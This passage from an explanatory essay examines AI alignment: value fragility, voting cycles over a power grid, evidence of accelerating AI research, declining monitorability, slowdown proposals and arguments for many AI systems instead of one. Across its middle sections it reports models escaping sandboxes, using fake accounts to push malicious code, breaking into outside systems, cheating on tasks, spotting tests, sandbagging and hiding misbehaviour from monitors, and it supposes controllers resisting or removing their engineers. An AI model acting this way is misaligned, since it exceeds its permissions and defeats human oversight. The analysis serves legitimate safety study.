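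Limited computing power makes agreement harder. Nayebi considers two agents who disagree only about the probability of a very rare event. If they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples, the number of samples they need to notice the disagreement may grow exponentially with D. Most disasters are rare, so he recommends concentrating tests on dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly.

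In this model, agreement gets harder as the number of agents grows. The N^2 is there because every agent has to agree with every other, and the number of pairs rises from 1 to 190 as the number of agents goes from 2 to 20. If nineteen controllers each had to agree only with one official, there would be 19 pairs to reconcile. Supporters of managed misalignment don't want all the systems in a plural ecosystem to agree, so the theorem is a stronger objection to a plan that needs all the systems to share one set of values than to theirs.

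A more basic limitation is that all of Nayebi's agents evaluate the same objectives and differ only in their beliefs and information. The smelter and the households could agree exactly on how much a power cut would harm each of them, and so count as agreeing in Nayebi's model, while still disputing who should get the power.

### Leaving a value off the list

Nayebi advises settling on a small set of values. He suggests corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and lets people switch it off. But a powerful system may sacrifice any value left off a short list.

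Suppose the controller's score covers cost and reliability but not the river that cools the power stations. The score goes up whenever a warmer river makes power slightly cheaper, so the controller has no reason to stop before the fish are dead. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits the general result to Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who in 2020 identified conditions under which leaving out any single attribute leads to catastrophe if the system optimises hard enough.

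Cross and colleagues show that a complete list may not be enough either. In their model, the AI system prefers more of every attribute people care about, but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Under some weightings, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction entirely. More generally, for any outcome in which no attribute can be improved without worsening another, there is a system that values all the right attributes and will push the world towards that outcome, however little people like it.

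In another of their models, a system controls two railway switches, which allow four arrangements. Its values match those of the people in charge for three of them. The fourth makes the trains crash, but the system rates it highest and so chooses it. With more arrangements, a single error is a smaller fraction but can still be fatal. If the states of the world form a continuum, a harmful system of this kind exists no matter how small the permitted disagreement is.

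These results show that such systems exist, but Cross and colleagues are clear that the results don't show how likely training is to produce one. The harmful value function in their continuous model has a thin spike at exactly the worst possible state, which they admit isn't natural. The restaurant example is more worrying, because getting a trade-off slightly wrong is an ordinary mistake. They propose limiting how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks an action from, say, the best tenth instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Rival systems might also stop one another from optimising too hard, which is part of the appeal of having many diverse systems.

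### Fair procedures and narrower targets

Some philosophers accept that people will keep disagreeing about values and seek agreement on a procedure instead. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises the idea that AI should follow human intentions or simply be helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that such rules give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that they have the wrong kind of justification. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

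Großmann considers this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but he objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The cycle on the grid shows why that is hard. Suppose the parties vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If they start with the smelter against the households, the coal plant stays off. The option left out of the first vote wins whichever pair they start with, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the outcome.

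Still, moving the problem can make it easier. The smelter and the households will never agree on who should get the power, but they might agree to take turns or draw lots. People similarly accept court rulings that go against them because they accept the process. In a 2025 article summarised by the research group MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current training methods don't yet justify this kind of acceptance. They examine crowdsourced judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, and conclude that none gives a model's answers to controversial moral questions enough justification or political legitimacy.

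Aiming only to prevent catastrophe also avoids the cycle. If all three parties rank a month-long national blackout last, a reward model can give it the lowest score without ranking the other outcomes.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) answer in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing...* that even "prevent human extinction" requires a choice between values once somebody turns it into a plan. People have to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now and which parts of human life they must preserve, and many cultures put sacred values above survival. This is true, but most of these disputes are about how much to give up for prevention, and people who disagree about that can still agree that a particular system must not cause a blackout.

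Großmann's point that nobody can list every catastrophe in advance is harder to answer. He describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. Everyone agrees that a pandemic would be terrible, but the system fails because nobody knew the relevant fact. A narrow target removes much of the disagreement about values but leaves the problem of prediction. It also leaves most of the controller's job unspecified, since a controller whose only goal was to avoid blackouts would run every coal plant day and night.

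### From plural values to plural AI systems

Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics. In their view, moral disagreement is permanent, and societies hold together through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise. The assumption they reject is close to Nayebi's setup, in which agents agree once they have exchanged enough messages.

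They conclude that a decentralised collection of specialised AI systems would be better than one system for everyone. Different communities would adapt the systems they use, and several overlapping authorities would set the rules. Their example is a joke that is acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that handles technical support. They argue that a single system that must suit every setting will fall back on bland answers, even if it has all the specialised systems' abilities.

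This doesn't show that we need many diverse systems. Leibo and colleagues attribute the blandness largely to the system's ignorance of its setting, and one of their proposals is to give AI systems much more information about where they are and whom they serve. A single system with that information could joke with the comedy writers and be polite to the customers. Leibo and colleagues also accept that all the specialised systems could branch off from one base model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety rules. These systems would serve many values, but they could share the same flaws, and one company would influence all of them. Conversely, rival companies could build very different systems that all serve the same narrow set of interests.

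Their better argument for decentralisation is that the drive for power may be too hard to remove from every AI system and every person, so institutions should prevent any one agent or close coalition from gaining overwhelming power. This argument would apply even if everyone had the same values, because a single dominant system could still fail. It depends on whether several AI systems would restrain one another, and moral disagreement among people isn't evidence that they would.

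Separate systems also would not settle the conflicts that make a single target hard to find. The grid has limited power, whoever controls it. Suppose the smelter, the households and the ministry each had a controller that served them perfectly, and any two controllers could impose a decision on the third. The same cycle would arise among the controllers, because whatever two of them agreed on, one of the two could get a better outcome for its side by switching to the third. To end the bargaining, they would need a rule that all three had to follow and somebody able to enforce it.

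## Whether a reliable method will be found in time, and whether time can be bought

No general test for alignment exists, and people will keep disagreeing about what a grid controller should do. Engineers might still align one particular controller with a target that most people can accept, but the remaining worry is that they will finish too late.

The argument for this worry has three premises. AI capabilities are advancing fast. The methods that control today's models may fail on systems more capable than the people and programs overseeing them. The first serious failure of such a system may do irreversible damage. Therefore someone has to find a method that works on such systems before anyone builds them, and at the present pace nobody will.

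The argument is about which comes first, so speeding everything up equally doesn't answer it. In the earlier example, the engineers needed thirty years to find a method, and the company planned to switch the controller on in three. If AI made both kinds of work ten times faster, the method would take three years and the controller about four months. The method arrives in time only if alignment research speeds up much more than other AI research, or if somebody slows the other research down.

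### How fast capabilities are advancing

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year's progress would have taken about two years at the old rate. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute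 does not explain it.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

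If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

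rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute).

With the same compute, doubling the rate therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately.

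Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her own formula, doubling the rate of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. So the acceleration continues only if each generation of models increases the researchers' effective labour by more than the next round of discoveries requires. METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the details.

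Another objection is that benchmarks mostly measure tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group that found AI capability clearly accelerating on several measures, warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is improving twice as fast at everything. But it doesn't weaken the timing argument, because much of alignment research is hard to verify. If AI speeds up only the work that people can easily check, alignment will fall further behind.

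### Whether present methods will keep working

Developers train language models largely on human judgements, which are limited by the judges' ability. Suppose the grid controller proposes a plan that no engineer fully understands. The engineers will approve it if it looks reliable, so training will favour plans that look reliable, whether or not they are. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that shows the general problem. As they optimised a model harder against a learned measure of quality, its true quality first rose and then fell.

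Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it made no redactions. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

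Oversight is also getting harder, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 paper for the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

On the other side, recent models behave much better in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic put several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment they were not supposed to reach outside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If present methods were already failing as models get stronger, we would expect these rates to rise.

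The models have also become better at recognising tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better than Mythos 5. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated.

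Test awareness alone can change the results. Großmann cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after further training on texts describing evaluation procedures. To separate the two explanations, a tester could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. But if it mentions a suspicion in 96% of cases, few cases remain for comparison, and it may suspect a test in some of those without mentioning it. The falling rates are still evidence of progress, since training that improves behaviour in tests probably improves some behaviour elsewhere too, but they don't show how the electricity company's controller will behave once it knows that it is running the real grid.

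### Whether the first serious failure could be corrected

Engineers usually learn from failures. After a blackout, they find the faulty relay, replace it and change the rules. This works because the relay can't stop them. A misaligned AI controlling the grid could cut power to the office where engineers would shut it down, or copy itself to computers they don't know about.

In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another AI company but did little economic damage. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

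The usual reply is that people will probably see small failures first and learn from them how to prevent large ones. The incidents of 2026 fit this quite well. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards of the public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

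But people can learn only from failures they notice. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems on three occasions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January, so for about seven months it hadn't known that one of its models had broken into somebody else's system. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The models in these four cases had been told that they were in a simulation, so the break-ins aren't evidence that they wanted to escape. But a developer can clearly overlook a serious failure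 even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

Researchers also learn less from small failures if a system behaves well until misbehaving would succeed. A model that recognises tests might produce no small failures, so the first visible one would be large. Nobody knows how likely this is, which is one reason estimates of the overall danger vary so much. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk. Mowshowitz thinks everyone will probably die if AI systems soon take over AI research completely.

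These estimates are personal judgements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment benchmarks may have learned to game them. An expert's estimate of 10% therefore doesn't rest on established measurements, as an engineer's estimate of how often a dam will fail does. But the case for caution doesn't depend on the exact number. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, a 1% risk is still far more than anyone would accept from a power station.

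### Improving alignment from one model to the next

Some people accept that the dangers are real but deny that a reliable method must come first. They think no single method will ever solve alignment, and that we don't need one. Developers train a model, find its faults, fix what they can and use what they have learned on the next model. Großmann, although pessimistic about guarantees, also describes safety as a continuing task that nobody completes. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, each method has to work on only a slightly more capable model than before, and the last model can help oversee the next.

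Anthropic's risk report relies partly on an inference of this kind. It argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also says that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is the main weakness of the inference.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose each new generation has a 95% chance of being as well aligned as the one before, and nobody repairs the faults that get through. After ten generations, the chance that no fault has got through is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 99% per generation, it is about 90%. The safety of gradual improvement therefore depends heavily on whether people can find and repair old faults. Faster progress makes this harder, because developers have either less time to study each model or a larger jump to the next.

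This is still the most plausible way for alignment to succeed without a breakthrough, and it is roughly what the companies are doing. But it requires alignment research to keep pace with capabilities at every step, and human researchers alone probably can't do that if AI is speeding up everything else.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures*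 (2026).

This result is impressive even though the models were small. The more important limitation is that somebody had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. The failures that worry people most, such as a model behaving well only while it suspects a test, have no reliable score.

Without a score, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. If an AI judges, people have to trust the judgement that the research was supposed to let them check. If people judge, they limit how fast the work can go, and a proposal that only looks convincing can fool them, just as the grid controller's plan can fool the engineers. In capabilities research too, according to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training,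 although researchers described signs that it might soon.

A capable model with aims of its own might also do the work badly on purpose, to avoid helping people control it or its successors. Anthropic's risk report covers one form of this threat, "diffuse sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. The report says safeguards would probably prevent this from causing catastrophic harm.

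Such underperformance would be hard to notice, because honest research on difficult problems often fails too. A company could get less safety work than it thought, while capabilities research, whose results are easier to score, continued as before. If the company caught a model holding back, training it to stop might only teach it to hide the behaviour better. Großmann cites research by Baker and colleagues which found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can have this effect on misbehaviour.

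The outlook is best for work whose results people can check without trusting whoever produced them, such as formal proofs, and worst for deciding what a specification has left out. AI will probably speed up alignment research a great deal, but so far there is little reason to think it will speed up the hardest parts more than it speeds up capabilities.

### Slowing down or stopping

If alignment research can't go fast enough, the obvious alternative is to slow capabilities research. That competes with relying on many diverse AI systems, since both are plans for what to do without a reliable alignment method.

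The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest, calling for a stop to AI development until someone has solved alignment. It would be hard to know when to restart. If alignment improves gradually and nobody can certify in general that a system is aligned, everyone may never agree that the problem is solved.

Proposals to slow down avoid this difficulty because they don't need an endpoint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had not thought this sensible in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about serious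 misalignment. He says researchers can now learn a great deal from them, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Companies can stop their own work quickly. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Cotra notes that Anthropic has also slowed some training to improve safety. These examples show that companies sometimes stop or slow work voluntarily, even when it sets them back. But OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, which is long enough to repair containment but far short of the year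 or two that Amodei wants. A company that stopped for a year would also expect its rivals, who are not far behind, to overtake it.

### Enforcing a slowdown

A longer slowdown therefore needs an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it. Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

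METR's weeks at Anthropic give an idea of how the first step might go. Anthropic was unusually open, but it kept the right to redact non-public information, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. That split is one of the things an inspector would most want to know during a slowdown.

Even a simple numerical limit can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has made progress about twice as fast as before. In August the company said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)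 agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. When a limit depends on an uncertain estimate, the company making the estimate has a lot of room for interpretation even if it acts in good faith, and a company or country that wanted to cheat would have more.

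Inspectors could limit computing power instead, because large data centres are hard to hide. The effect would be modest, since METR is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. In Cotra's simple model, halving the compute for experiments would lower the rate of discovery by only about 29%. A tighter limit would do more, but it would also affect everyone who uses AI for other purposes.

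Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could be useful in an emergency, but these agreements are still far from a limit that inspectors could check.

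Some critics object to the power enforcement would require, however well it worked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the employees' statement by arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control is the greater danger, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Others suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules because they were losing ground. Both Zuckerberg and the companies he criticises have commercial reasons for their positions, so their motives are little help in judging who is right.

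The concern about power is serious in any case. To stop anyone in the world from training a powerful model, an authority must be able to inspect every large data centre and shut it down. If it is also allowed to exempt its own projects, it can give itself a decisive advantage. A slowdown meant to prevent one AI system from dominating the world would then have created the conditions for a singleton. Two rival governments that inspect each other would be less dangerous, since neither could exempt itself without the other noticing. But they would have to agree on what counts as a violation, and each would need to believe that the other could not build a superintelligence in secret.

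## The case for many AI systems instead of one

If nobody finds a reliable alignment method and nobody can enforce a slowdown, people will have to live with powerful AI systems that they can't fully trust. Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by installing spares, such as a second cooling pump in a power station. Supporters of using many AI systems hope that the systems would also restrain each other, so that if one AI controller tried to seize the power grid, a second would stop it.

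### The history of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the number of dominant systems will depend largely on how quickly AI improves. If it goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before anyone else gets close, and can then form a singleton. If it takes many years, several projects may reach superintelligence at about the same time, which he called a multipolar outcome. He didn't think this would be safe, because competition could wear away much of what people value and one of the competitors might still take over later.

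OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wrote in their December 2015 founding announcement that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. Altman argued in an interview at the time that humanity can contain its villains because most people are good, and that many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. This argument assumes that most of the AIs are aligned, so it offers no guidance if we can't trust any of them.

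Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether a superintelligence has to be an agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a collection of AI services that could together do any intellectual task better than people, with each service doing a limited job with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system rewriting itself. On a power grid, one service might forecast demand, a second might propose switch settings and a third might look for faults in the proposals, while people make the decisions. None of these services needs a long-term plan for the grid. The safety comes mainly from limiting each system's task rather than from giving the systems conflicting aims, although Drexler also considered how people could use untrusted systems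 to check one another.

The industry has only partly followed this plan. Companies use many specialised tools, but they also sell general agents because customers often prefer to hand over the whole job.

Some recent writers predict that superintelligence will consist of many minds, whether or not anybody plans it that way. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect AI to develop through many interacting minds, as earlier evolutionary transitions did. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, observe that single, massively capable models now dominate the industry's products, and argue for groups of models that work together. Both papers may be right that the best performance will come from many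 systems working together. But systems that work together smoothly don't necessarily check one another, and the better they cooperate, the more the group resembles one powerful agent.

Altman still prefers many systems to one. In Cheeky Pint's October 2026 interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he said he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with a trillion IQ. According to Parekh, Altman reasons that society is robust because many people keep one another in check. He had worried that AI would move towards one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents that check and compete with one another more promising.

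The word "slightly" matters because a trillion slightly superhuman AIs couldn't restrain a vastly more intelligent one built by somebody else. Altman seems to recognise this. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the leading companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. A trillion copies of one OpenAI model also wouldn't be a plural ecosystem, for the same reason that a hundred copies of one grid controller aren't.

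In the same month, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had described three possible endgames to OpenAI's employees. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives the details in Chinese. The leading companies could accept an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, they could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it stops everyone else from continuing. Altman prefers the inspectorate and opposes dominance by one company, but he told his staff that OpenAI can't afford to fall behind. None of these endgames is a self-governing ecosystem of many developers. Even the inspectorate, which would leave many developers in business, would need the authority to stop any of them.

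### What managed misalignment and plural AI would build

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want developers to make AI agents differ on purpose. Each agent would have its own objective function, the measure it tries to maximise. One might aim for the best overall outcome, another might follow moral rules regardless of the outcome, a third might seek the truth, and a fourth might explore whatever is new. The first agent would cut off a hospital from the grid if this prevented greater harm elsewhere, and the second would refuse.

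Under the proposal, people would team up with whichever agents are most aligned with human interests. There would be no central coordinator, because it would be one more agent that people can't fully control. The AI systems would hold most of the power, and people would be like a small party in parliament that can decide who governs only as long as the larger parties stay divided.

King's College London describes this as a model in which no AI system "is allowed to dominate", but it is unclear who would enforce this. If people could reliably stop any system from dominating, they would already have much of the control that the proposal assumes they lack. If they can't, the proposal depends on the AI systems stopping one another without anyone making them do so.

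Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also conclude that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm humanity, and that the primary risk is people misusing it. This conclusion fits poorly with a plan to stop AI systems from dominating. If misuse is the main risk, agents that are easy to influence may be a liability, because criminals can influence them too.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction author, proposes a different approach, which he calls plural AI. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts two ways people hope to make powerful AI safe. In one, the most trustworthy developers happen to finish first and build a single system so well that it is safe. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from decentralised systems, checks and balances, and billions of people being able to protect themselves.

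In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), an interview he republished, Naam says that competition among several companies with closed models already carries much less risk than one dominant laboratory. He says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk of monopoly further. Companies whose websites are under attack could use the same AI as the attackers to find and repair weaknesses. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He doesn't ask anyone to design agents with conflicting values. In the world he describes, the people, companies and governments that use AI hold the power, and the systems are tools rather than rival parties.

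Either proposal could therefore be largely achieved without the other. If a billion people all used the same excellent open model, they would have most of the broad access Naam wants but none of the diversity Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want. If one government owned a dozen AI systems with very different aims, its citizens would get the diversity but not the broad access.

Naam also predicts in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that nobody will monopolise AI, partly because customers can switch between language models very easily, whereas changing operating systems means replacing programs and learning new habits. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will capture all the customers. But a company can gain a decisive advantage without customers, by keeping its strongest model to itself and using it for research or hacking.

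### The argument, premise by premise

Supporters differ in what they would build, but the safety argument for many systems has roughly this form:

1. Nobody can make a superintelligent AI system that people can fully trust.
2. AI systems that people build differently will want different things.
3. Systems that want different things will resist one another's attempts to dominate.
4. This resistance will protect people.
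5. Therefore, many different systems are safer than one.

Even if alignment is possible in principle, the first premise holds as long as every method available in time leaves a serious risk. That is quite plausible, given how weak the current evidence about alignment is.

Whether the second premise holds depends partly on what developers choose to do. Under managed misalignment, they would deliberately give agents different objectives. Without such a policy, the outcome depends on competition, and companies that sell to the same customers have reasons to build similar systems. Training is also imprecise, so two agents with different instructions may still have similar underlying aims, or may differ in ways that nobody intended.

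A good argument for the third premise is that an AI system will probably get less of what it wants if a system with other aims takes over the world. For example, a controller that wants cheap electricity and one that wants clean electricity each lose if the other gains total control, so each has a reason to prevent that, even if neither cares about people. Because the fallback relies on the systems' self-interest instead of their goodness, it appeals to someone who has given up on alignment.

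But the same reasoning applies to human control. If engineers can switch off or retrain the cheap-electricity controller, it has a reason to resist them as well. Both controllers might gain by removing the engineers first and then dividing the grid. The third premise therefore holds only if the systems see one another as greater obstacles than people are, or distrust one another too much to make a deal.

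Parekh offers a simpler reason for confidence. He wrote in 2024, and repeated in November 2026, that in a world with billions of AIs, one AI taking over would be as unlikely as one human taking over. The comparison is weaker than it looks because no human is a thousand times more capable than the next or can make a million copies of himself overnight. Billions of AIs would restrain one another the way humans do only if their abilities, including their computing power, remained fairly similar.

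The fourth premise fails if people get hurt in the struggle. Suppose the two controllers fight over a power line by sabotaging each other's equipment. Each prevents the other from dominating, but the hospital loses electricity. The systems' resistance to one another protects people only if it blocks harmful actions without doing comparable harm. One way to achieve this is for the systems to deter one another from attempting a takeover.

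If all four premises are true, many systems would provide a kind of protection that a single system lacks. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because having many systems also adds dangers. More things can go wrong, more people have access to dangerous abilities, and each developer has less time to make its system safe. The argument needs a further premise, that these added dangers are smaller than the danger people avoid by not depending on one system.

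### From impossibility to likelihood

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues present their proof that full control is impossible as the main reason to rely on many systems. But a network of agents is one larger program, so the same proof applies to it. No proof guarantees that the network will stay balanced or protect anyone.

In the preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues come close to admitting this. They argue that diversity can slow convergence on harmful behaviour "if it ever happens", and add that nobody can prove whether it will. Yet in the published conclusion they claim that the same uncomputability "ensures" a relationship among AI systems that lets people or friendly AIs counteract harmful ones. Uncomputability can't ensure this, because we can't infer from it which side a particular agent will take.

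Unpredictable agents aren't necessarily diverse. A hundred copies of an unpredictable controller will all do the same thing if they are given the same inputs and random numbers. Agents can check one another only if they behave differently in the right situations, and showing that they do requires evidence about those particular agents.

Groups are often easier to predict than their members, which is the best reason to think that a large ecosystem of AI systems could be more orderly than the agents in it. An insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash this year, but it can estimate quite accurately how many will. It can do this because it has many drivers, no single crash matters much to it, and most crashes don't cause others. These conditions hold much less well for a few superintelligent systems that learn from one another and compete for the same resources, so their collective behavior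 would be harder to predict.

Supporters of many systems therefore need to show that a catastrophe is less likely with many systems than with one, and supporters of a single system need to show the opposite. Neither side can skip this comparison by citing a proof that perfect control is impossible.

Whether many AI systems are safer than one depends on how many turn against people and how reliably the rest can stop them. Suppose careful engineers can build one controller with a 10% chance of turning against people, and nothing could stop it if it did. Suppose instead that competing companies rush to build a hundred controllers, and at least one is almost certain to turn against people. If exactly one does, the hundred are safer only if the rest would stop it more than 90% of the time. If three do so at different times, the rest would have to stop each one more than about 96.5% of the time,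 because 0.965^3 is about 0.9.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and different assumptions would favour many systems. The single controller might be just as rushed, perhaps because its maker had to win a race first, making its risk 50% instead of 10%. The other controllers might also detect sabotage so well that hardly any rebellion succeeds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim that the probability of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, but this assumes that the agents are independent.

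### What the debate experiment found

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether misaligned agents would produce a resilient ecosystem. They held ten ethical debates in each of two groups of models. The first group was mainly proprietary models (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok) but also included LLaMA, whose weights Meta publishes. The second group consisted of open models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek.

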